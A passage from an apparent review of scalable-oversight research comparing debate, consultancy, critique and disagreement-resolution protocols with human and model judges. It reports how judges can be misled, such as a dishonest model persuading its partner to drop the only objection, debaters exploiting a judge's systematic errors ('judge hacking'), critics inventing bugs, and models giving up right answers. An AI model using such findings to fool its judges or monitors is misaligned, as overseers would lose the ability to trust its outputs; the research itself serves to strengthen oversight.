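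That last comparison depends on one model being right more often than its partner. In a second test, the researchers dropped questions at random until each model was right about half the time. Disagreement resolution then beat debate in eleven of the twelve combinations, averaging about 59 per cent to debate's 42. Always accepting one model's answer would have scored about 50 per cent, so the discussion did help in this test.

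### What the theorems add

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* also offers three theorems. The first is that outside advice is guaranteed to help only if at least one adviser is more capable than the judge. In the proof, two advisers know nothing and disagree, so each is right half the time. They both settle on the first one's answer and the judge accepts it, so a judge who could have done better than 50 per cent alone is now worse off.

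The second theorem explains why the choice of judge matters so little. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, then

accuracy ≈ P(both end up right) + q × P(they still disagree),

where q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two models that still disagree. In the experiments each pair of models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, taking the three question sets together. Replacing the judge could therefore change a pair's overall accuracy by at most about four points.

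The third theorem concerns the comparison with debate. A very weak judge is close to guessing after a debate, so disagreement resolution wins if the models usually talk each other into the right answer. The proof bounds how often they do so using β, the average squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

P(both end up right) ≥ 1 − 8β.

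The theorem guarantees more than 50 per cent only if β is below 0.0625. The experiments counted high confidence as 0.75, so a model that was always right and always highly confident would score (1 − 0.75)², exactly 0.0625. The measured scores were between 0.07 and 0.14 on turns that ended with the right answer, and between 0.41 and 0.55 on turns that ended with a wrong one. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these models, and the case for the protocol depends on its measured accuracy.

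The theory predicts that disagreement resolution's advantage over debate should shrink as judges improve, because a better judge gets more out of a debate but little more out of an agreed answer. With GPT-4o and Claude, the researchers ranked three judges on each question set, adding GPT-4 to the original two. Disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate with the weakest judge, and 3.7 and 2.8 points behind with the two stronger ones. The direction fits the prediction, but the ranking is uncertain. On GPQA, where a random guess is right 25 per cent of the time, GPT-4o mini scored 24.6 per cent alone and Gemma 3 4B scored 26.2, a difference of two questions out of 126.

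### The agreement trap

The models can also talk each other into the wrong answer, which the researchers call the agreement trap. This happened most often with GPT-4o and Claude on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude was right on 63.6 per cent of the disputed questions before the discussion, but GPT-4o mini, as judge, was right on only 38.6 per cent after it. Almost every discussion ended in agreement, so the model that started with the right answer must have given it up on about six questions in ten. Double consultancy, where neither model could give way, scored 58.0 per cent with the same judge.

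These models readily agreed with each other. GPT-4o switched to the other model's answer in 86 per cent of its turns. About three-fifths of these switches were from wrong to right, and the rest were from right to wrong. The models' stated confidence was little help in spotting wrong answers. The measured β values were not far from those of a model that always claimed high confidence, which would be 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong.

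The judge, GPT-4o mini, didn't catch these errors either. Its instructions allowed it to overrule an agreed answer, but it accepted 605 of 607, so leaving it out would hardly have changed the results. The protocol worked much like multi-agent debate and came close to the hypothetical OpenTrust, where the judge always agrees. It may still be a good way to get answers from two models that a developer trusts, but it adds very little as a check on models that the developer does not trust.

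The researchers assume that the models are cooperating in good faith, and argue that debate would be just as vulnerable to dishonest ones. That seems too generous to their protocol. If one of two debaters is dishonest, the judge still hears the other argue for the truth to the end. Under disagreement resolution, a dishonest model that persuades its partner to switch removes the only objection. The experiments didn't test this, because none of the models was trying to defend an answer it believed to be false. The researchers did tell models to be more or less agreeable, and let them pick the most persuasive of several drafts, but accuracy on GPQA stayed between 66.7 and 71.4 per cent, compared with 67.5 normally.

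Because of how the questions were chosen, the published averages also don't measure overall accuracy in use. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. They agree on 700 and are right on 600 of those. They disagree on 300, and one of them is right on 240 of those. The published averages apply only to the 240. Disagreement resolution would get about 149 of them right and debate about 118, for totals of 749 and 718 out of 1,000. Disagreement resolution would therefore lead by about 3 percentage points across all the questions, compared with 13 on the 240.

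The 100 questions on which both models gave the same wrong answer are a bigger problem than the difference between the two totals. Disagreement resolution never starts on those questions because the models agree. An open debate like those Kenton and colleagues ran would still take place, since the opponent has to argue against the first model's answer even if it would have given the same one.

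## How strong the critic and the judge must be

Some judges in Kenton and colleagues' study saw a correct objection and still chose the wrong answer. An objection helps only if the critic has found a real flaw and the judge can recognise it, so its value should depend on the ability of both. Critique is the simplest protocol for studying this. One model lists the faults in a finished piece of work, and a person or a weaker model evaluates the list. There is no need for a rival answer, and nobody has to defend a falsehood.

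### Critics that find flaws and invent them

OpenAI researchers first tried critique as an aid for people. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. Paid labellers listed all the faults they could find in a summary. Those who saw eight critiques from the model listed about 50 per cent more faults than those who saw none.

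A longer list of criticisms may just contain more mistakes, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Labellers found that flaw 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. The summary writers judged 71 per cent of the assisted criticisms valid, against 73 per cent of the unassisted ones. Labellers made more criticisms in total with help, so mistaken ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

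Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. But the models could sometimes tell that a summary was poor without being able to say what was wrong with it, and a judge can only use the flaws that the critic states. They found no clear sign that this gap between recognizing and stating flaws closed as models grew.

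*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studied critiques of computer code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in ChatGPT's programs, noted each one, and then rated critiques of the altered programs. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4. It caught many more of the hidden bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about fifty minutes on each program. For errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63 per cent of the time.

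CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also reported more false ones, so a developer has to balance thoroughness against reliability. Contractors who edited the model's critiques did better on this trade-off. They often deleted its comments, and their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer false bugs than the model's.

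These experiments measured the quality of the criticism, not the verdicts based on it. McAleese and colleagues reported results only on programs with known bugs, so they could not show how often a critic would persuade someone to reject a correct program.

### A proposer, a critic and a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues measured the verdicts in 2026, on a mixture of right and wrong solutions. Their proposer-critic debate has four steps:

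1. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem.
2. Another copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution. It tries to solve the problem independently, tests the solution on difficult cases, and declares that it agrees or disagrees, with its reasons.
3. The proposer and the critic exchange rebuttals, both writing at the same time.
4. A weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct.

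Opening-only debate leaves out the rebuttals. In full consultancy, the proposer explains and defends its solution with no critic. In opening-only consultancy, the judge sees only the solution. The researchers nearly always used the same solutions in all four formats, so differences in the scores reflect what the models said about a solution, not its quality.

The researchers began with about 980 competitive programming problems, where a solution has to pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, a model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid, where it must get every cell right. They later added more than 700 competition mathematics problems.

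The table gives the judge's macro-F1, which weights the recognition of right and wrong solutions equally. Each row names the strong model, then the judge. The best score is in bold.

| Task | Models | Full debate | Opening-only debate | Full consultancy | Opening-only consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | **0.906** | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | **0.773** | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
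| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | **0.709** | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | **0.750** |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | **0.625** | 0.541 | **0.625** |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | **0.846** | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | **0.791** | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | **0.752** | 0.741 | 0.729 |

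Full debate did best in three rows and opening-only debate in another three. On maths, the smaller Qwen pair did equally well with a critic's opening and with no discussion, and the gpt-oss pair did best with no discussion. No format did best in every row, though some of the margins are tiny. *No One Monitor Fits All*, a 2026 workshop comparison of ways to monitor AI agents, likewise found that the best strategy varied with the monitoring model and the type of task.

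Full consultancy does not come first in any row. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says consultancy can induce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, and in several rows the judge did do worse with the proposer's defence than with the solution alone. Beating full consultancy is therefore a modest achievement, which full debate managed by a significant margin in five of the eight rows.

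The fairest test of the critic compares opening-only debate with the bare solution, because the two differ only in the critic's first message. That message added 17.7 points for Gemini, 14.0 for Opus, and 18.5 on code and 6.8 on maths for the larger Qwen pair. In the other four rows, it changed the score by at most 2.3 points in either direction.

### What the critic knows that the judge doesn't

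Elasky and colleagues found that models could check a solution more easily than produce one in all five pairings in their original puzzle and code experiments. The strong models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the problems but correctly assessed 76 to 91 per cent of solutions. This difference is an obvious explanation for the gains, but it also appeared in the two pairings in which debate brought no improvement.

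They propose a narrower condition with two parts. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims, not just summarise them. The next table tests the first part, again using macro-F1. The critic's scores come from the published counts of its correct and incorrect stances.

| Models and task | Judge, solution alone | Critic's own stance | Judge after the critic's opening |
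|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Opus, puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Larger Qwen pair, code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss, code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Smaller Qwen pair, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

In the first three rows, the critic was much better than the judge, and the judge rose to about the critic's level. In the last two, the judge had little or nothing to gain. Elasky and colleagues call the gpt-oss critic's disadvantage slight, but it is about six points by the counts. The judges that failed to benefit were not the worst at marking a solution on its own, and on code the gpt-oss judge was the best of the three.

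On code, replacing the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had written the arguments reduced full debate's lead over full consultancy from 14.0 points to 3.3. The lead shrank because the stronger judge did better than the weaker one when there was no critic, while scores with a critic hardly changed. This is probably the best evidence that the gap in strength between critic and judge matters, because both judges read the same transcripts, including the critic's messages.

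The wording of the judge's instructions mattered too. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to look for an input on which the program failed. This sometimes led the judge to invent bugs. It once claimed that a program would overwrite the end of a list, although the line above prevented that. With a simpler prompt, the smaller judge did better in consultancy, and debate's lead fell to 7.3 points, which the researchers regard as the more robust estimate. With both the simpler prompt and the stronger judge, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant. However, the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss's score in every format, perhaps partly because that judge then produced more verdicts that the software could not read.

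### Checking a claim or repeating it

Two of the published transcripts illustrate the second part of the condition. In one programming problem, the task is to build a tree with a given number of nodes whose branch sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted totals too small to be possible. When the judge saw only the solution, it ran the examples from the problem statement, found nothing wrong and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic argued that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1. The judge worked this out for itself, made up a three-node example that neither debater had used, and found that the program failed on it.

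In the other problem, the proposer's program gave the wrong output when the input was zero, and the critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge replied, incorrectly, that the program had a special rule for zero, and it accepted the program with a confidence of 0.99.

To measure how common each behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge's verdict was correct and mark whether the judge had done any checking of its own. In the three pairings that gained from debate, the judge had checked in at least 91 per cent of the debates reviewed. The gpt-oss judge checked 82 per cent of the time in full consultancy but only 31 per cent in full debate, and the smallest Qwen judge's rate fell from 67 to 53 per cent. Having a critic seems to have made these two judges less careful. No person verified the labels, so the differences between formats are more reliable than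 the exact rates.

Even judges that did check seem to have relied heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The corresponding figures were 0.903 and 0.564 with gpt-oss, and 0.775 and 0.522 with the smaller Qwen pair. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which must explain some of the drop. The researchers concede that the judge probably did little more than rubber-stamp the critic, despite instructions to verify. That is a little too harsh, because a judge that always followed the critic would have had zero recall whenever the critic was wrong.

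The evidence for the second part of the condition is weaker than the evidence for the first. Both parts held in the three pairings where debate helped, and both failed in the other two, so the experiments can't show whether a judge who never checks anything would gain just as much from a good critic.

### Which errors the critic prevents

Debate improved on full consultancy mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Wrongful acceptances fell from 18.3 to 8.3 per cent of all verdicts with Gemini, from 27.7 to 18.5 per cent with Opus, and from 16.0 to 8.7 per cent with the larger Qwen pair on code. Wrongful rejections changed by less than three percentage points. This favours debate for developers who train on the verdicts, since their greatest risk is rewarding bad solutions. But about 39 per cent of Opus's solutions were wrong, and the judge accepted nearly half of those even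 after a debate.

The Opus result looks different when the baseline is the judge seeing only the solution. In that setting, the judge wrongly rejected solutions in 21.0 per cent of all cases and wrongly accepted them in 16.0 per cent. After the critic's opening, wrongful rejections fell to 0.8 per cent, but wrongful acceptances rose to 19.2 per cent. The critic had mainly reassured the judge about good solutions that the judge could not verify itself. The verdicts became much more accurate overall, but in training, the judge would have rewarded slightly more bad solutions with the critic than without it.

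The critics, too, erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions, which they did in 7 to 20 per cent of all cases. They objected to a correct solution in less than 2 per cent of the puzzles and in 3 to 11 per cent of the programming problems. The researchers think false objections are more common for code because a made-up account of what a program does can look convincing to someone who isn't running it. In a puzzle, the worked examples quickly expose a made-up rule.

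### Rebuttals that change almost nothing

Rebuttals, which might be expected to expose such false objections, rarely changed the verdict. Full debate and opening-only debate led to the same decision on 99.2 per cent of the puzzles with Gemini and 94.1 per cent with Opus, and on 96.3 per cent of the programming problems with the larger Qwen pair. With the smaller Qwen pair, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections but did not make the judge more accurate.

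The transcripts suggest why. One critic solved a puzzle correctly but misread a 6 in the proposer's grid as a 7 and declared the solution wrong. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its claim. Another critic forgot to update a counter when it traced a program by hand, and it repeated the faulty trace after being told of the omission. A rebuttal can't correct a critic's mistake if the critic won't recheck its work, and a judge who has already sided with the critic may not recheck it either.

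Rebuttals can raise new points. The critic raised the case of the zero input only in its last speech, and the judge ignored it. In general, though, the critic's opening supplied nearly all the benefit with about half the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). On code, the larger Qwen pair used about 60,000 tokens per full debate and 31,000 per opening-only debate. Arnesen and colleagues' double consultancy results had already suggested that rebuttal adds little on hidden stories. Elasky and colleagues' models had not trained in the protocol, so their result doesn't show what extra rounds might add during training.

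### How far the results reach

Five pairings can suggest a condition but not establish it. The two failures are also inconclusive, because the original code experiments could have missed a real gain of about three points with gpt-oss and about five with the smaller Qwen pair.

In every pairing, the critic and the judge came from the same family of models. A reader of the researchers' online post pointed out that related models may interpret each other's arguments better, or they may miss the same errors. The researchers thought the second effect more likely and planned to test mixed pairs. If they are right, a critic from another developer might help more than these results indicate.

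The tasks were also unusually easy to mark, since a developer could run the programs on test cases without asking a judge. Elasky and colleagues chose such tasks because they needed correct labels to tell whether the judge was right. In their earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate had raised the judge's false-positive rate to 90 per cent, from 30 per cent when the judge saw only the solution. They traced this to faulty labels and checked all 1,140 tasks, finding ambiguous instructions, broken tests or similar problems in 57 per cent. Their explanation is plausible, but the favourable results come from tasks with carefully selected labels, which the research plans and long reports that most need oversight will not have.

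The maths results have a related weakness. The researchers at first left maths out because a solution can reach the right number by a bad argument. If a critic correctly objects to such an argument, the objection is scored as an error because the number matches the answer key.

### Debate or a scaffolded grader

Julian Michael objected that the protocol is not really debate. The critic thinks the problem through, picks the side it believes, and shows its reasons to the proposer and the judge. Michael thought this sounded like "a scaffolded grader", meaning a single grading system built from several model calls.

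Elasky and colleagues replied that they were studying a game in which the players' interests partly coincide, and sketched a reward scheme for training. If the critic disagrees with the proposer, one of them gains and the other loses. If they agree, both lose when they are wrong and get zero when they are right.

The reply only partly answers the worry about incentives. Without an answer key, the judge has to notice that both models are wrong before they can be penalized. If the critic accepts a false solution, the judge gets no objection and must assess the solution alone, in the cases where the judge is weakest. If the two models' rewards were strictly opposed, the critic would always have something to gain by attacking the solution.

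The figures also support Michael's description. After hearing the critic, judges were about as accurate as the critic itself, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its stance without a judge. A judge is worth having when the critic might be dishonest, and none of these critics had a reason to be.

### Why the weakest judges gained elsewhere

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the judge is above some minimum level of ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* seems to suggest the opposite, since its weakest judges gained most when the two strong models were free to change their answers, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

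The two studies used different baselines. Elasky and colleagues measured the gain over hearing the proposer alone, or over no discussion. The other study's 6.3-point advantage for the weakest judges is over a debate in which each model had to keep defending its first answer. Very weak judges did badly in those debates, which made it easier for disagreement resolution to look good by comparison. The evidence on judge strength also comes only from the pairing of GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, because the researchers found too little difference between judges on the questions where GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 disagreed.

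The questions also differed, which matters because a second opinion is worth more when it comes from a model that reached a different answer independently. Disagreement resolution covered only questions on which two models from different developers gave different answers, one of them right. Elasky's critic assessed every solution, including those where a model from the proposer's family was likely to make the same mistake.

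The most important difference is probably what a judge can learn without following the arguments. In a debate with fixed positions, the two models always disagree, so the judge learns nothing from the disagreement itself. A critic that is free to agree reveals its opinion by the side it takes. Under disagreement resolution, the models usually end with a shared answer, which the judge in that study almost always accepted. In the last two protocols, a judge can do well by adopting the view of models that know more, even if it understands little of what they wrote.

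This reading makes the findings easier to reconcile. Judges gained little from Elasky's critics when the critics were no better at marking than the judges. In the other study, the advisers were far more capable than the judges, and agreement let the judges use that advantage without choosing between arguments. The gains in both cases depend on the stronger models being honest about what they believe.

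## Human judges and model judges

Most recent experiments use language models as judges because people are slow and expensive. A developer may still want people to judge the most important questions, so we need to know whether results with weak models also apply to people. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped both human and model judges answer questions about stories they could not read. On tasks without a hidden text, the best available comparison suggests that debate helps people but does little for most models.

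### Lay judges and unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments on ten topics, including mirror-image molecules, lab-grown embryo models and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each participant first said which of two general statements about a topic was true. They then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After three rounds of debate or consultancy, they chose again.

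In the supersonic aircraft example, the general question was whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The true specific statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. One debater cited Concorde and the 1973 ban. The other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Debaters had 100 words a turn, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up, so a judge who had never heard of Concorde could only decide which account seemed more believable.

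Of the 92 people who judged a debate on the question they had just answered, 38 were right beforehand (41.3 per cent) and 53 afterwards (57.6 per cent). Nineteen corrected a mistake and four gave up a right answer, and the improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Of the 80 people who questioned a consultant, 41 were right beforehand (51.25 per cent) and 39 afterwards (48.75 per cent). Yet their average confidence rose more than the debate judges' did, from 57 to 73 compared with 58 to 68.

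This is good evidence that debate corrected more people than it misled, but weaker evidence that it beats consultancy. A significant gain in only one group does not by itself show that the groups differ significantly. The nine-point gap between the final scores could easily happen by chance in groups this small (p is about 0.24 in a simple test of two proportions). The difference between the two groups' changes, about 19 points, is more convincing (p is roughly 0.03 before any correction), but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Its final score was also not clearly better than chance, since 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9 per cent of the time.

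Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different point within the same topic. They scored 58.4 per cent, with a confidence interval of 49 to 67 per cent. The researchers suggest that the benefit of debate carried over, but the interval is too wide to be sure.

### Models that already knew the answers

The same debates had very different effects on model judges. The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after each exchange.

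| Judge | Protocol | Before | After | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8 | 90.4 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9 | 96.0 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3 | 78.9 | 0.068 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4 | 76.6 | 0.041 |
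| Llama 3.1 8B | Debate | 74.4 | 62.8 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Debate | 68.2 | 58.6 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3 | 47.5 | below 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 was the only model that gained significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to lose six points in debate, but the loss was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.068). Its loss in consultancy was significant, though its final scores under the two protocols were too close to tell apart.

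These figures also show why experimenters need to measure what judges believe before a debate. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85 per cent of the time before it read one, probably because the facts were in its training data, so final accuracy alone makes it look far better than people at judging debates. A separate condition in which judges answer directly gives the average starting point, but not how many judges changed their minds or in which direction. If the average stays the same, perhaps no judges changed their minds, or perhaps the debate misled as many as it corrected.

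The model judges also had little room to improve because their starting scores were high. Gemini 3 Flash could gain at most seven points. Elasky and colleagues had already found that critics helped only judges who were worse than the critics at marking solutions.

Carro and colleagues wrote a true or a false general belief into the models' instructions so that some would start out wrong. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy barely changed after the debate, going from 52.3 to 50.8 per cent. It rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent with the false one, though neither change was significant. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. People who held the false general belief improved from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent.

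The models are hard to compare with people here because a prompt assigned their point of view, which is different from believing it. The prompt told them to answer from that point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may only have been following the first instruction.

The small open models tended to choose whichever argument they read first. With no assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for the truth came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. The table averages the two orders, so much of the apparent harm from debate was due to this tendency.

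### Judges with opinions about the subject

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have firm views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics to judge claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked. GPT-4o argued both sides in a debate or one assigned side as a consultant, and could cite reference sources. Each protocol had 448 sessions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the sessions.

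| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate scored ten points higher than consultancy overall (p < 0.01), mostly because consultants misled mainstream judges. In 76 sessions, a consultant argued for the wrong answer to a mainstream judge who had started with the right one. The consultant changed the judge's mind in about 60 per cent of these sessions, compared with 39 per cent for sceptics in the same position.

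Sceptics did 4.7 points better with debate than with consultancy. The paper's text gives p = 0.2 for this difference, although a figure caption calls it significant. The study therefore doesn't establish that sceptics do better with debate, or that the choice of protocol matters more for mainstream judges than for sceptics (p = 0.13). Because each of the 68 participants judged many claims, the 896 sessions provide less evidence than 896 independent judgements would.

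The sceptics began only two to four points behind, so a person's general outlook on the pandemic was evidently a poor guide to whether they would get a particular claim right. Someone who believes in masks may wrongly reject the claim that homemade masks block less than surgical ones. Experimenters should therefore record a judge's answer to the exact question as well as their broader attitude.

Rahman and colleagues also used models as judges. GPT-4o was right after 69.8 per cent of debates, almost the same as for people. When the researchers told it to judge as someone with a participant's age, politics and views on COVID-19, it was right 77.3 per cent of the time, or 78.5 per cent if the debaters knew the persona too. They see this as a sign that such judges could supervise frontier models. However, GPT-4o was judging copies of itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about how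 a weak judge would do with a stronger model.

A model can also match people's average score without giving the same verdicts. The judges with personas agreed with the real participants on 66.1 per cent of debates. If two judges have accuracies a and b and their errors are unrelated, they agree on a share of questions equal to

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Unrelated judges with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.78 would agree 61 per cent of the time, so the personas agreed with the people they imitated only slightly more often than chance would predict.

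### Judges with opinions about the model

People checking a system that is usually right tend to expect it to be right again. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation bias* by telling participants that the model was right most of the time but not always.

In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They gave a probability for each option, chatted with GPT-3.5 Turbo and answered again. The model's answer was right on three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read arguments for both options, as in double consultancy. Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by always accepting the model's answer (p = 0.007).

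Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, but it helped on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The result matches the nine-task study of 2024, in which model judges caught more of the strong model's mistakes in open debate than in open consultancy.

In the other experiment, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not help. Freelancers who received it scored 73 per cent, and the others scored 74 per cent. Ten people who did the research without any AI answer also averaged 73 per cent.

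After the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The researchers offered the second wave of participants $15 per correct answer, but this did not prevent the effect. They attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. That probably explains part of it, but the questions that misled GPT-4 may also have turned up misleading search results, and the experiment can't separate the two causes. Neither experiment included a debate with rebuttals, so neither shows how well debate would work under these conditions. A simple precaution is to keep the judge from learning which answer the model favours.

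Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and people working alone. On the experiment's factual questions, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. If so, their advantage came from knowing things the model didn't, and it will shrink as models learn more.

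### Votes and discussions

Several judges might catch mistakes that one would miss. Voudouris, Witte and Akata made a theoretical case for this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a diverse jury could reduce this danger. An argument that exploits one judge's weakness may fail with judges who don't share it.

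Adding judges who make the same mistakes brings little benefit. Suppose that each of K judges errs with probability ε, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the share of judges who err is

ε(1 − ε)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

If the errors are independent, seven judges cut the variance to a seventh of a single judge's. If the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.8, they cut it by only 17 per cent. *SLMJury* (2026) uses this relation to explain its results with small language models that marked answers right or wrong. The best panel of three scored 89.61 per cent, barely more than the best single judge's 89.55, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

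Even when judges are independent, a majority vote lowers accuracy if each judge is usually wrong. For example, three judges who are each right 40 per cent of the time will reach the right verdict only 35 per cent of the time.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting human judges who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three, after collecting the data. The majority vote was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Both gains from before to after the debate were significant (p = 0.028). Weighted voting had the highest final score of any human protocol in the study, but it was right in only two more groups than the simple majority. Individual judges across two of the human conditions averaged 61.3 per cent after a debate, so most of the improvement seems to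 have come from the debate itself.

Discussing a debate afterwards did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In one condition, 127 people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes in small online rooms with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, one person discussed the debate with two language models, and the person's accuracy went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a change well within random variation.

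Discussion could make model judges less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigned a mixture of true and false beliefs, had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent (p = 0.022). Some of that drop of 19 verdicts comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted the roughly 16 panels that failed to agree as wrong.

Even when consensus was not required, judges in the minority were about three times as likely to switch as judges in the majority. On panels of three copies, minority judges who held the right answer abandoned it 25.8 per cent of the time, while those who held the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7 per cent of the time. On panels of seven, the figures were 16.5 and 8.6 per cent. Minority judges switched more often when they were right, although the difference on panels of three was not significant after correction.

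Panels that combined different models showed the opposite pattern. With seven judges, correct minorities gave in to the majority 11.1 per cent of the time and mistaken ones 27.8 per cent, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent (p = 0.006). This supports the argument for diverse juries, but these panels also varied the judges' personas, so we can't tell which kind of diversity helped. Carro's group did not test voting on diverse panels, and their debaters were not trying to exploit a particular jury. Expanding panels from three judges to seven produced no significant gain under any protocol.

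A team that uses a panel should collect each judge's verdict before any discussion. If only one judge noticed a flaw, that judge may change sides during the discussion.

### Replacing people with a model judge

These studies cannot show how a team's own model judge will compare with people. Carro's human groups were small, the debates contained at most 600 words, and no subject expert checked the statements. The models also knew most of the answers. On longer or harder questions, people might lose track of the argument sooner than models do.

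The team should start with questions from its own work and answers that experts have verified. Some questions should concern facts too recent or too private to have been in the model's training data, because otherwise the test may measure only what the model has memorised. An accuracy of around 80 per cent is uncertain by about eight percentage points in either direction with 100 questions, and by about four with 400.

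For each question, the team should record the model judge's answer before and after the debate, and count separately the wrong answers it corrected and the right answers it abandoned. The team should also run each debate with the arguments in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the model is not judging the arguments on their content alone.

People should judge a sample of the debates the model judges, so the team can compare their verdicts on each question. The most important cases are wrong answers that people reject and the model accepts, because switching to a model judge would introduce these errors.

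A team that plans to send only doubtful cases to a person needs to test the model's stated confidence separately. Confidence was somewhat useful as a filter for human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments, where those who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time. Gemma, however, reported confidence above 93 even when its accuracy had fallen sharply. Models with a false assigned belief were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so the filter would have let through many of their worst mistakes.

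A new judge may also need a different number of rounds. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, an extra rebuttal almost made up for a weaker judge. If the verdicts will serve as rewards, the team has to repeat all these checks throughout training to catch judge hacking.

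## Using a protocol to train a model

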